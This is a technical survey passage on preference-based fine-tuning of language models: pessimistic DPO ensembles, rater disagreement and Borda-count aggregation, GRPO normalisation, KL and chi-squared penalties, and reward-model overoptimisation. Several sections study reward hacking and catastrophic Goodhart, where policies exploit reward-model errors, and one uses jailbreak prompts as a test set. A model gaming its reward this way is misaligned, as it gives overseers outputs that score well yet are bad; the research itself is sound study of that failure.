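*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to an ensemble of policies. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, with its own low-rank adapters. A shift in the logistic function makes each policy learn a smaller reward gap from the same data. PEPO then gives each answer the lowest probability any policy assigns to it, after a correction, and rescales the results to sum to one.

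The correction deals with the undetermined constant. Suppose two policies are optimal at β = 1 for rewards of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) on answers A, B and C. Taking the lower probability for each answer and rescaling gives C a probability of 0.24, although the policy that is optimal for C's lower reward gives it only 0.07. Barla and colleagues adjust each member by its average implicit reward on answers to the same prompt in the other subsets, divided by β. If those answers are A and B equally often, C's probability becomes 0.07. But a prompt that appears only once in the dataset, or not at all, may have no such answers.

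One can draw an answer from the combined policy by sampling an answer from one member and accepting it with probability equal to the ratio of its combined weight to its weight under that member. This takes longer when the members disagree. For large-scale tests, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the members' probabilities token by token.

Their guarantee depends on how well the data cover the answers of a good policy π*, through the coefficient

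C* = Σ π*(y)²/π_data(y),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. If π_data equals the reference model in the running example, the coefficient is 3.3 for a policy that always answers B and 10 for one that always answers C. The corresponding bound for DPO uses the largest value for any policy, here 10, even when one only wants to do as well as the policy that answers B. Earlier pessimistic variants of DPO also avoid this, but they require knowledge of π_data, which developers lack when the answers come from people or proprietary models.

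The theorem covers only finite tables of prompts and answers. With N comparisons, the shortfall from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/√N but grows with the number of possible answers, so the bound has no practical value for free text. The formula also requires 16 members even for one prompt, three answers and a 10% chance of failure, while the experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models worked well with two or three.

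In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose over the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off if it had enough ensemble members. Stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint, which weakens the case for using early stopping in place of a prior. PEPO also beat two pessimistic variants of DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate was 76.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, against 70.7% and 69.7% for the variants, and 87.2% on Mistral-7B, against 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding more members eventually made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less training data.

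### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can reveal only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of its variance comes from a mistake that all the models share. The models' scores will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.45, while the error of a five-model average has a standard deviation of 0.92. Adding more models would barely reduce the average's error.

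Pessimism helps little when all the reward models overrate the same response. Suppose response C has a true reward of 0, but five reward models give it scores from 3.8 to 4.2. At β = 1, the policy gives C a probability of 0.79 if it is trained on the mean score and 0.76 if it is trained on the lowest. If it were trained on the true reward, it would give C a probability of 0.07.

Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Hahami and colleagues, ensembles helped with both best-of-n sampling and PPO, but their members could make the same errors, and using the lowest score could work worse than using the mean when the ensemble was small or its members too alike. Zhai and colleagues write that Eisenstein's group addressed this by varying the random seed during pretraining, which makes members more diverse but takes much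 more compute than varying it during fine-tuning.

In their summarisation experiment, Fisch and colleagues created useful diversity by training the five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the policy often most closely matched a reward model that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

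This success depended on knowing that length was the problem. PEPO gives its members separate subsets of the comparisons, but if the raters consistently reward confident falsehoods, every subset will contain that bias.

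## What preference fitting averages when raters disagree

The methods so far mostly assume that one reward function is correct and that the developers don't know which. But raters may want different things. In the earlier example of an uncertain reward, A and B were worth 0 and 1, and C was worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. If all raters share one reward function, more comparisons will show whether C is worth 0 or 4, because the raters will prefer C to A 50% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. If half of the raters value C at 0 and half at 4, the overall rate stays at 74% however many comparisons the developers collect.

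Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the same result for this mixed population as for one in which everyone has a reward gap of 1.05, since both prefer C to A 74% of the time. With enough data, the posterior becomes narrow around 1.05, although no rater has that gap and the average gap is 2, so a narrow posterior isn't evidence that raters agree. To detect the mixture, developers need to know which labels come from the same person. Someone who judges the pair twice would repeat their choice 73% of the time in the mixed population and 62% of the time in the uniform one.

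### An answer's average chance of winning

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting orders answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here means an answer's average probability of beating the other answers in the dataset.

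The proof looks at the fitted rewards, where the derivative of the loss is zero. With unlimited data and equally frequent pairs, this gives, for every answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c),

where both sums run over the other answers c. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each answer's average win rate exactly, even if they get individual pairs wrong. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. The ordering survives a penalty on squared rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity back to the mathematician Zermelo, long before anyone applied it to language models.

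Borda count ranks answers in the same order as their average reward across raters if individual raters' deviations from that average are independent between answers and have the same distribution for every answer. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. Ordinary noise in people's judgement can satisfy these conditions, but the guarantee no longer applies when some answers are more divisive than others.

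### A mild majority and a badly harmed minority

Suppose that 90% of raters have the running example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but C badly harms the other 10%. Each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards.

| Answer | Reward for 90% | Reward for 10% | Average reward | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
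| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| C | 2 | −20 | −0.2 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

C has the lowest average reward but the highest fitted reward. Making the harm a hundred times worse would not change the fit, because the minority already votes against C almost every time.

Borda count can also rank answers differently from majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the majority picks the answer with the higher average reward in every pair, yet the fitted rewards rank the second-best answer above the best. The best answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The second-best wins only 40% against the best but 90% against the worst, so its average win rate is higher, at 65%.

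A better algorithm would not solve the problem if it used the same anonymous labels. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and raters always choose the answer they value more. If B is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest, its average reward is 1. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average reward is −1. In both cases B wins half the time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar result for two raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even with unlimited comparisons, any algorithm's estimate of their mean reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

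Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues on how much this can reduce average reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and raters prefer one answer to another with probability σ(η·gap), where the gap is the difference in reward, so a larger η means more decisive raters. In the worst case, the ratio of the best answer's average reward to the Borda winner's is at least about η and at most on the order of η². Every rule that uses one comparison per rater can lose a factor of about η/2. Much of the loss therefore comes from information missing from the comparisons.

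The average reward is also a debatable standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count limits their influence. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of reward depends on how consistently someone chooses, so a careful rater can appear to have stronger preferences. Under Borda count, however, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

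### Labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompt often revealed the objective, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite objective. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer got the higher reward.

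Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of rewards. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, as PURM does, and fits

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs probabilities for ten possible reward values. The developer can then score an answer by its mean or, more cautiously, by the 1% quantile, a value that its reward falls below only 1% of the time.

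| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

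The improvement comes from the caution, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The distributions did reflect the conflict, as the answers in the mean-and-deviation version explained 89% and 77% of the variance in reward when the labels followed only one objective, but only 53% when they followed both. The researchers did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so the jailbreak rates describe only the models' scores.

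The spread here represents disagreement rather than uncertainty from limited data, as Siththaranjan and colleagues state. It also cannot recover the average reward, because anonymous comparisons do not determine that average. The formula treats the rewards of the two answers as independent, although the same rater judges both. The cautious rule can reject an answer that a minority badly needs, because a normal distribution is symmetrical. The researchers' example of hidden context is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Those grants matter a great deal to a few users, so a penalty on spread could further suppress information about them.

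### What DPO inherits

DPO fits the same likelihood, so its implicit rewards have the same order. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with unlimited data, π/π_ref ranks answers by Borda count. The policy's own probabilities can have a different order. IPO's reward, the average win rate, is itself a Borda count.

With the harmed minority and the usual reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO's optimum at β = 1 assigns probabilities of 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24 to A, B and C. The average-reward target assigns C only 0.05. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum produces C 99% of the time, whereas the average-reward target almost always produces B.

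Developers often settle disagreements before training by taking a majority vote on each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Majority voting also removes the conflicting labels that keep DPO's reward gaps finite.

When raters disagree, the result depends on how often each answer appears in the dataset. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups give answer A rewards of 6 and 3, answer B rewards of 1 and 9, and a compromise, C, rewards of 4 and 4. If C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, DPO ranks B above A, which agrees with the average reward. At 4%, it ranks A above B. If all raters had the same Bradley–Terry rewards, the sampling would not affect the order.

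Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in rewards they estimated from opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option for 136.

### Near-duplicate answers

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) if a third option never affects how it ranks two others. Borda count violates IIA. A related property of choice models, also called IIA, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Bradley–Terry model's extension to longer lists has this property, but people's choices often violate it.

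Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate this with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, each gets half of the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" at one half, but a model that assumes IIA and gives all three answers equal rewards predicts one third for each.

Fitting such a model to real choices can give the less popular kind of answer the higher reward. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer, and each query offers two near-identical answers of that kind and one of the other. The two popular answers each get 30% of the choices and the other gets 40%, so the fitted reward of the less popular kind is higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If each query instead offers one answer of each kind, the fitted reward of the popular kind is higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

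Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a small PaLM 2 reward model and a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 served as the rater and chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4 predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When the training data had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%.

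For reward modelling and DPO, this failure requires at least three answers per query. Methods that use log π as the reward can fail even with two. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of text and the rest want another, and there are 10 equivalent texts of the first kind and n of the second. With enough data, inclusive learning, one such method, produces the popular kind with probability 15/(15 + n), which is 0.6 when n is 10 but 0.13 when n is 100. Xu and colleagues therefore expect a bias towards long answers, like that of a uniform prior over texts.

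Ordinary training on pairs is still sensitive to duplicates when raters disagree, because each copy counts as another opponent in the Borda average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change other answers' rewards. In a test with simulated raters and descriptions of Paris, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. They fix this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so that near-copies share one weight. With these weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity between texts.

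### Using information about the raters

Shirali and colleagues target the average reward because each rater's rewards are determined only up to an added constant. A weighted sum across raters is the only way to combine the rewards that gives the same ranking whatever those constants are.

Their first method corrects DPO's likelihood. If the gap between two answers has mean m and variance V across raters, then

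P(preferred) ≈ σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·V.

In the population that values C at 0 or 4, m is 2 and V is 4 for C against A. The formula gives 0.72, which is much closer to the true 0.74 than DPO's σ(2) = 0.88. Estimating V requires at least two labels from each rater, because it depends on how strongly one person's choices are correlated.

This correction works poorly for the harmed minority. The variance of the gap between C and A is about 44, but the estimator gives 1.1 even with perfect data, because it uses choice probabilities, which barely change once the harm is large.

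An exact method exists when the types of rater are equally common and every pair has a label from each type. It trains only on pairs where all the types agree, and multiplies the implicit reward gap in DPO's loss by the number of types. This works because, when the types agree, the odds that they all prefer one answer rather than the other are the product of each type's odds, and so depend only on the sum of their reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this general form that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

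Requiring raters to agree can discard almost all the data. If ten raters represent the population with the harmed minority, they will agree about A and C less than once in 100 million comparisons. When Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three simulated types who preferred different lengths, the exact loss raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs. But they avoided losing data by redrawing the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. As a more practical method, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the data.

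### Aggregation in GRPO

GRPO adds another step at which the training method can change how preferences combine. It samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, study the policies at which this training would stop changing, ignoring the clipping of updates. These policies satisfy

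π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β),

where a(y) is the answer's expected normalised reward in groups that the policy itself generates. The formula has the same form as the earlier target for a forward KL penalty, because GRPO's penalty, as originally implemented, behaves like one at such a policy.

In a group of two, normalisation turns the rewards into +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. GRPO then favours answers by how often they win, as Borda count does, but compares them with answers from the current policy instead of a dataset. In very large groups, a(y) becomes the answer's average reward after subtracting the policy's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. As the policy concentrates on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty has less effect.

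Suppose two answers have fixed rewards, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.04, GRPO raises that probability to 0.96 with groups of two and 0.999 with very large groups, whether the reward gap is 10 or 0.001. The ordinary RLHF target would leave the probability at 0.10 for a gap of 0.001.

When raters disagree, group size can reverse which answer is favoured. Suppose A and C are the only answers, and a randomly chosen member of the population with the harmed minority scores each one. C beats A 90% of the time, so groups of two favour C. Very large groups favour A because its average reward is higher. In ordinary RLHF, however, the scores come from a fitted reward model, which has already aggregated the raters' preferences by Borda count.

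Normalisation also affects how much different people's prompts contribute to training. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that if the policy's answers succeed with probability ρ for a group of users, the average size of that group's training signal is proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)). A group with a success rate of 50% therefore gets 1.7 times the signal of one at 10% or 90%. The paper attributes this difference to the normalisation, but without division by the standard deviation the ratio would be larger, at 2.8. It proposes normalising each answer's reward by the past mean and standard deviation for the user's group.

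A similar problem arises when developers combine several objectives and normalise each one separately. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that separate normalisation divides each objective's intended weight by its current spread within the group. If helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights but spreads of 2 and 0.5, their effective weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and these weights change as the policy changes. Adding the weighted rewards before normalising keeps the intended weights.

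## KL penalties as protection against wrong rewards

A fitted reward can be wrong because raters disagree or because there are too few comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to protect against such errors. The KL-regularised objective equals the average reward a policy would still earn if an adversary changed the rewards as harmfully as certain limits allow. The penalty therefore protects a policy only if the actual reward errors stay within those limits.

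### A game against an adversary

Let the adversary subtract an amount Δr(y) from the reward of each answer, where a negative Δr raises the reward. Its choices must satisfy

Σ π_ref(y)·exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Call the left-hand side S. Dividing each term by S gives a probability distribution, q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(Δr(y)/β)/S. The KL divergence of any policy π from q cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[Δr]/β + log S.

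Since log S is at most zero, the adversary can reduce the policy's average reward by at most β·KL(π‖π_ref). It reaches this maximum when S = 1 and q = π, which requires

Δr(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The penalised objective is therefore a worst case:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = min E_π[r − Δr],

where the minimum is over all the changes the adversary may make. RLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case.

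The worst-case change is DPO's implicit reward, which in this game is what the adversary takes away. At the optimum it equals r minus β·log Z, and in the running example at β = 1 that constant is 0.77:

| Answer | Reward | π_ref | π* | Δr | Reward after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.77 |

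Every answer ends up with the same reward, so shifting probability between answers doesn't change the policy's expected reward. A policy that always answers C does worse, because the adversary can lower C's reward by log 10, or 2.30, to −0.30. A copy of the reference model keeps its reward of 0.50.

The adversary cannot lower C's reward without raising A's or B's. If A and B are unchanged, the sum is 0.9 + 0.1·exp(Δr(C)/β), which exceeds 1 for any positive Δr(C). Even with unlimited increases for A and B, the adversary can lower C's reward by no more than β·log 10. By Jensen's inequality, no permitted change reduces the reference model's average reward.

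### Where the result came from

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive the constraint above and call the set of changed rewards it allows the robust set. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their constraint contains exp(β·Δr). They credit Ortega and Lee (2014) with the adversarial interpretation of a KL penalty for a single decision, including the worst-case change and the indifference result. Eysenbach and Levine extended the idea to decisions over many steps, but only for entropy bonuses.

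Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a more general theorem in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. It covers any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The policy that maximises such an objective also maximises expected reward under the worst-case reward function. This is weaker than it sounds for a language model that writes one answer, because when the worst-case reward function gives every answer the same value, such as 0.77, every policy maximises expected reward.

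Derman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a set of rewards that a designer wants protection against and deriving the penalty that provides it. They also covered changes in how the environment responds to actions. Brekelmans and colleagues found a robust set for the KL penalty that is larger than Derman's and has a different shape, although the worst case over each set gives the same objective.

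Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's changes to the rewards in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With a weak penalty, the adversary could change the rewards only slightly, and the agent behaved almost as if there were no penalty.

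### Why an entropy bonus gives different protection

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model give the same optimal policy, but their objectives differ by β·log n, where n is the number of possible answers. This constant matters here because the adversary's limits depend on the objective's value as well as on which policy maximises it.

For the entropy bonus, the worst-case change subtracted from the reward is β·log π(y), which is never positive, so the adversary never lowers a reward. In the running example at β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the adversary raises the three rewards by 2.41, 1.41 and 0.41. The objective is 2.41, higher than any actual reward. Because the guarantee covers only increases in reward, it is of little use to anyone worried about overrated answers.

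With the KL penalty towards a uniform reference, the same policy has an objective of 1.31. The adversary now raises A by 1.31 and B by 0.31, and lowers C by 0.69.

The missing constant also explains why Eysenbach and Levine reached the odd conclusion that a stronger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust. Their constraint, Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1, omits the reference probabilities, so the set it defines shrinks as β grows. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that when the uniform reference is included, a stronger penalty protects against a larger set of rewards.

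### A worst case that ignores the evidence

The robust set assigns no probabilities to the rewards in it, so the game does not average over a posterior. Nor does the set depend on preference data, except through the fitted rewards at its centre. Suppose raters compare A with C another 10,000 times and the fitted rewards stay the same. The posterior for the gap between them becomes much narrower, but at β = 1 the adversary can still lower C by 1.23. (The pessimistic effective reward comes from a different adversary, who loses power as evidence accumulates.)

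Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent may turn uncertainty about the reward into regularisation, and mention learning from human preferences as an application. To do this, a developer would have to choose π_ref and β so that the robust set matches the errors the reward model is likely to make. Developers usually use the supervised fine-tuned model as π_ref, regardless of what the comparisons cover.

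### Errors that the penalty does not contain

We can measure the protection against a particular error. Let e(y) be the amount by which the fitted reward overrates answer y. Subtracting β·log Σ π_ref·exp(e/β) from every error brings the errors within the adversary's limits, which gives a floor on the true average reward of the optimal policy:

E_π*[true reward] ≥ β·log Z − β·log Σ π_ref(y)·exp(e(y)/β).

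Suppose C is really worth 0 instead of 2. At β = 1, the floor is 0.77 − 0.49 = 0.27. The policy's expected reward is 0.38, and the reference model's is 0.30. If C is really worth −20, the floor falls to −18.9. The policy's expected reward is then −6.5, far below the reference model's −1.7.

Even a modest reward error can cause trouble when the answer is rare. If the reference model gives an answer probability p, the adversary can lower that answer's reward by at most β·log(1/p). For a nonsense text with a probability of one in a million, this limit is 13.8 at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates that text at β = 0.1, putting it 3 points above otherwise equal answers, the target distribution multiplies its odds by e^30, or about 10^13, and the policy produces it almost every time.

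The floor disappears if the average of exp(e/β) is infinite. This happens for every β when the error is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε.

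Their proof raises the probability of values above a high threshold t to c/t. The mean then rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and let c = 10. The last column of the table shows the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, defined in the next subsection.

| Threshold t | Probability above t under Q | Under P | Rise in average error | KL | Chi-squared |
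| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

By contrast, if the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 can raise the average error by at most 0.55, and one of 0.0003 can raise it by at most 0.024.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while their true quality is about the same as the reference model's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Other policies also score highly on the objective, so training may not produce these ones.

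Errors do much less harm when they are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the measured reward is V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore gets the same true quality as it would from an error-free reward, but moves further from the reference model.

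Independence is essential, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting for extreme measured reward then selects answers of middling quality with large errors. (They give the limiting quality as 0. It is actually 1, but it does stop growing.)

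To see whether rewards have light or heavy tails in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results suggest light tails, although the search did not cover all possible texts.

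Researchers have often observed overoptimisation, and light tails alone do not prevent it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors depend on text quality, because texts that exploit its mistakes also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works. Bounding the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it can introduce a new error when the true reward has extreme values. For instance, a trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

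### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

The table above points to a possible remedy, since the chi-squared divergence rises as the KL divergence falls. Its definition is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²],

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's answers. KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, and chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

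E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √(χ²(π‖π_ref) · Var_ref(e)).

This bound needs only the error to have finite variance under the reference model, whereas the KL bound needs a finite average of exp(e/β). Variance is also closer to what training controls, because a reward model trained on the reference model's answers can have a small average squared error on them and still be badly wrong about a few rare ones.

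Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the fitted and true rewards under the reference model, and measure each improvement over that model in standard deviations. If ρ is positive, then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ)·(fitted improvement − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

When C's true reward is 0, the correlation in the running example is 0.49. At β = 1, the optimal KL-regularised policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.78, and the formula guarantees that its true reward exceeds the reference model's by at least 0.065. The actual improvement is 0.079. The adversarial game's floor of 0.27 guaranteed no improvement because it was below the reference model's 0.30. When C's true reward is −20, the correlation is negative and the theorem does not apply.

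The formula also suggests penalising the square root of the divergence with coefficient σ·√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward. A more accurate reward model therefore needs a weaker penalty. But estimating ρ requires some access to the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficient in their experiments by trying several values.

In the RLHF experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the fitted reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. After training, the median true reward over five runs was 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between their medians was smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

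For tasks with many steps, the choice of divergence mattered less than whether the penalty compared individual actions or the whole distribution of states and actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the fitted reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A KL penalty on individual doses gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on the distribution of states and actions gave −48,900, and a chi-squared penalty on the same distribution gave −47,600. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

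Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring the same divergence into DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and clips very large reward gaps. This corresponds to penalising both divergences at once. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β at most. Under a KL penalty alone the factor can reach exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are about 21 and 500 million.

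In an example from Huang and colleagues, a safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two rare answers have probabilities of 0.005 each. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. All remaining answers have a reward of 0. If developers collect 100 comparisons of answers from the reference model, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the fitted reward may favour the wrong rare answer.

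If it does, the KL-regularised target at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 99.5% of the time, while the χPO target gives it 5% of the time and the safe answer 95%. Strengthening the KL penalty to β = 0.2 also helps, raising the KL-regularised target's share of safe answers to 83%. But a stronger penalty lowers the reward obtained wherever the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate example, that no value of β gives DPO as good a trade-off as χPO.

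The guarantee for χPO depends on the same coverage coefficient as PEPO's, which equals 1 + χ² for the policy one wants to match. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so it is not very informative for realistic amounts of data.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

The best-known measurements predate most of this theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then scored the policies that they produced. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting model, the true reward gained followed

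d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. In both cases the true reward first rises and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, a penalty raised the fitted reward but produced no measurable gain in true reward. Its effect on true reward resembled stopping training early. This fits the theory, because maximising the penalised objective means finding the highest fitted reward at each distance, which need not bring a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. The strong penalty that Coste and colleagues needed for a single reward model also lowered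 the final score, as one might expect from stopping early.

DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their win rates as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimization.

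These studies left open how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

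where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the one for normal variables used above. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m normal variables exceeds the mean by at most about σ·√(2·log m).

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, raising M from 1,000 to 1 million increases the budget from 7.6 to 14.5 and the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

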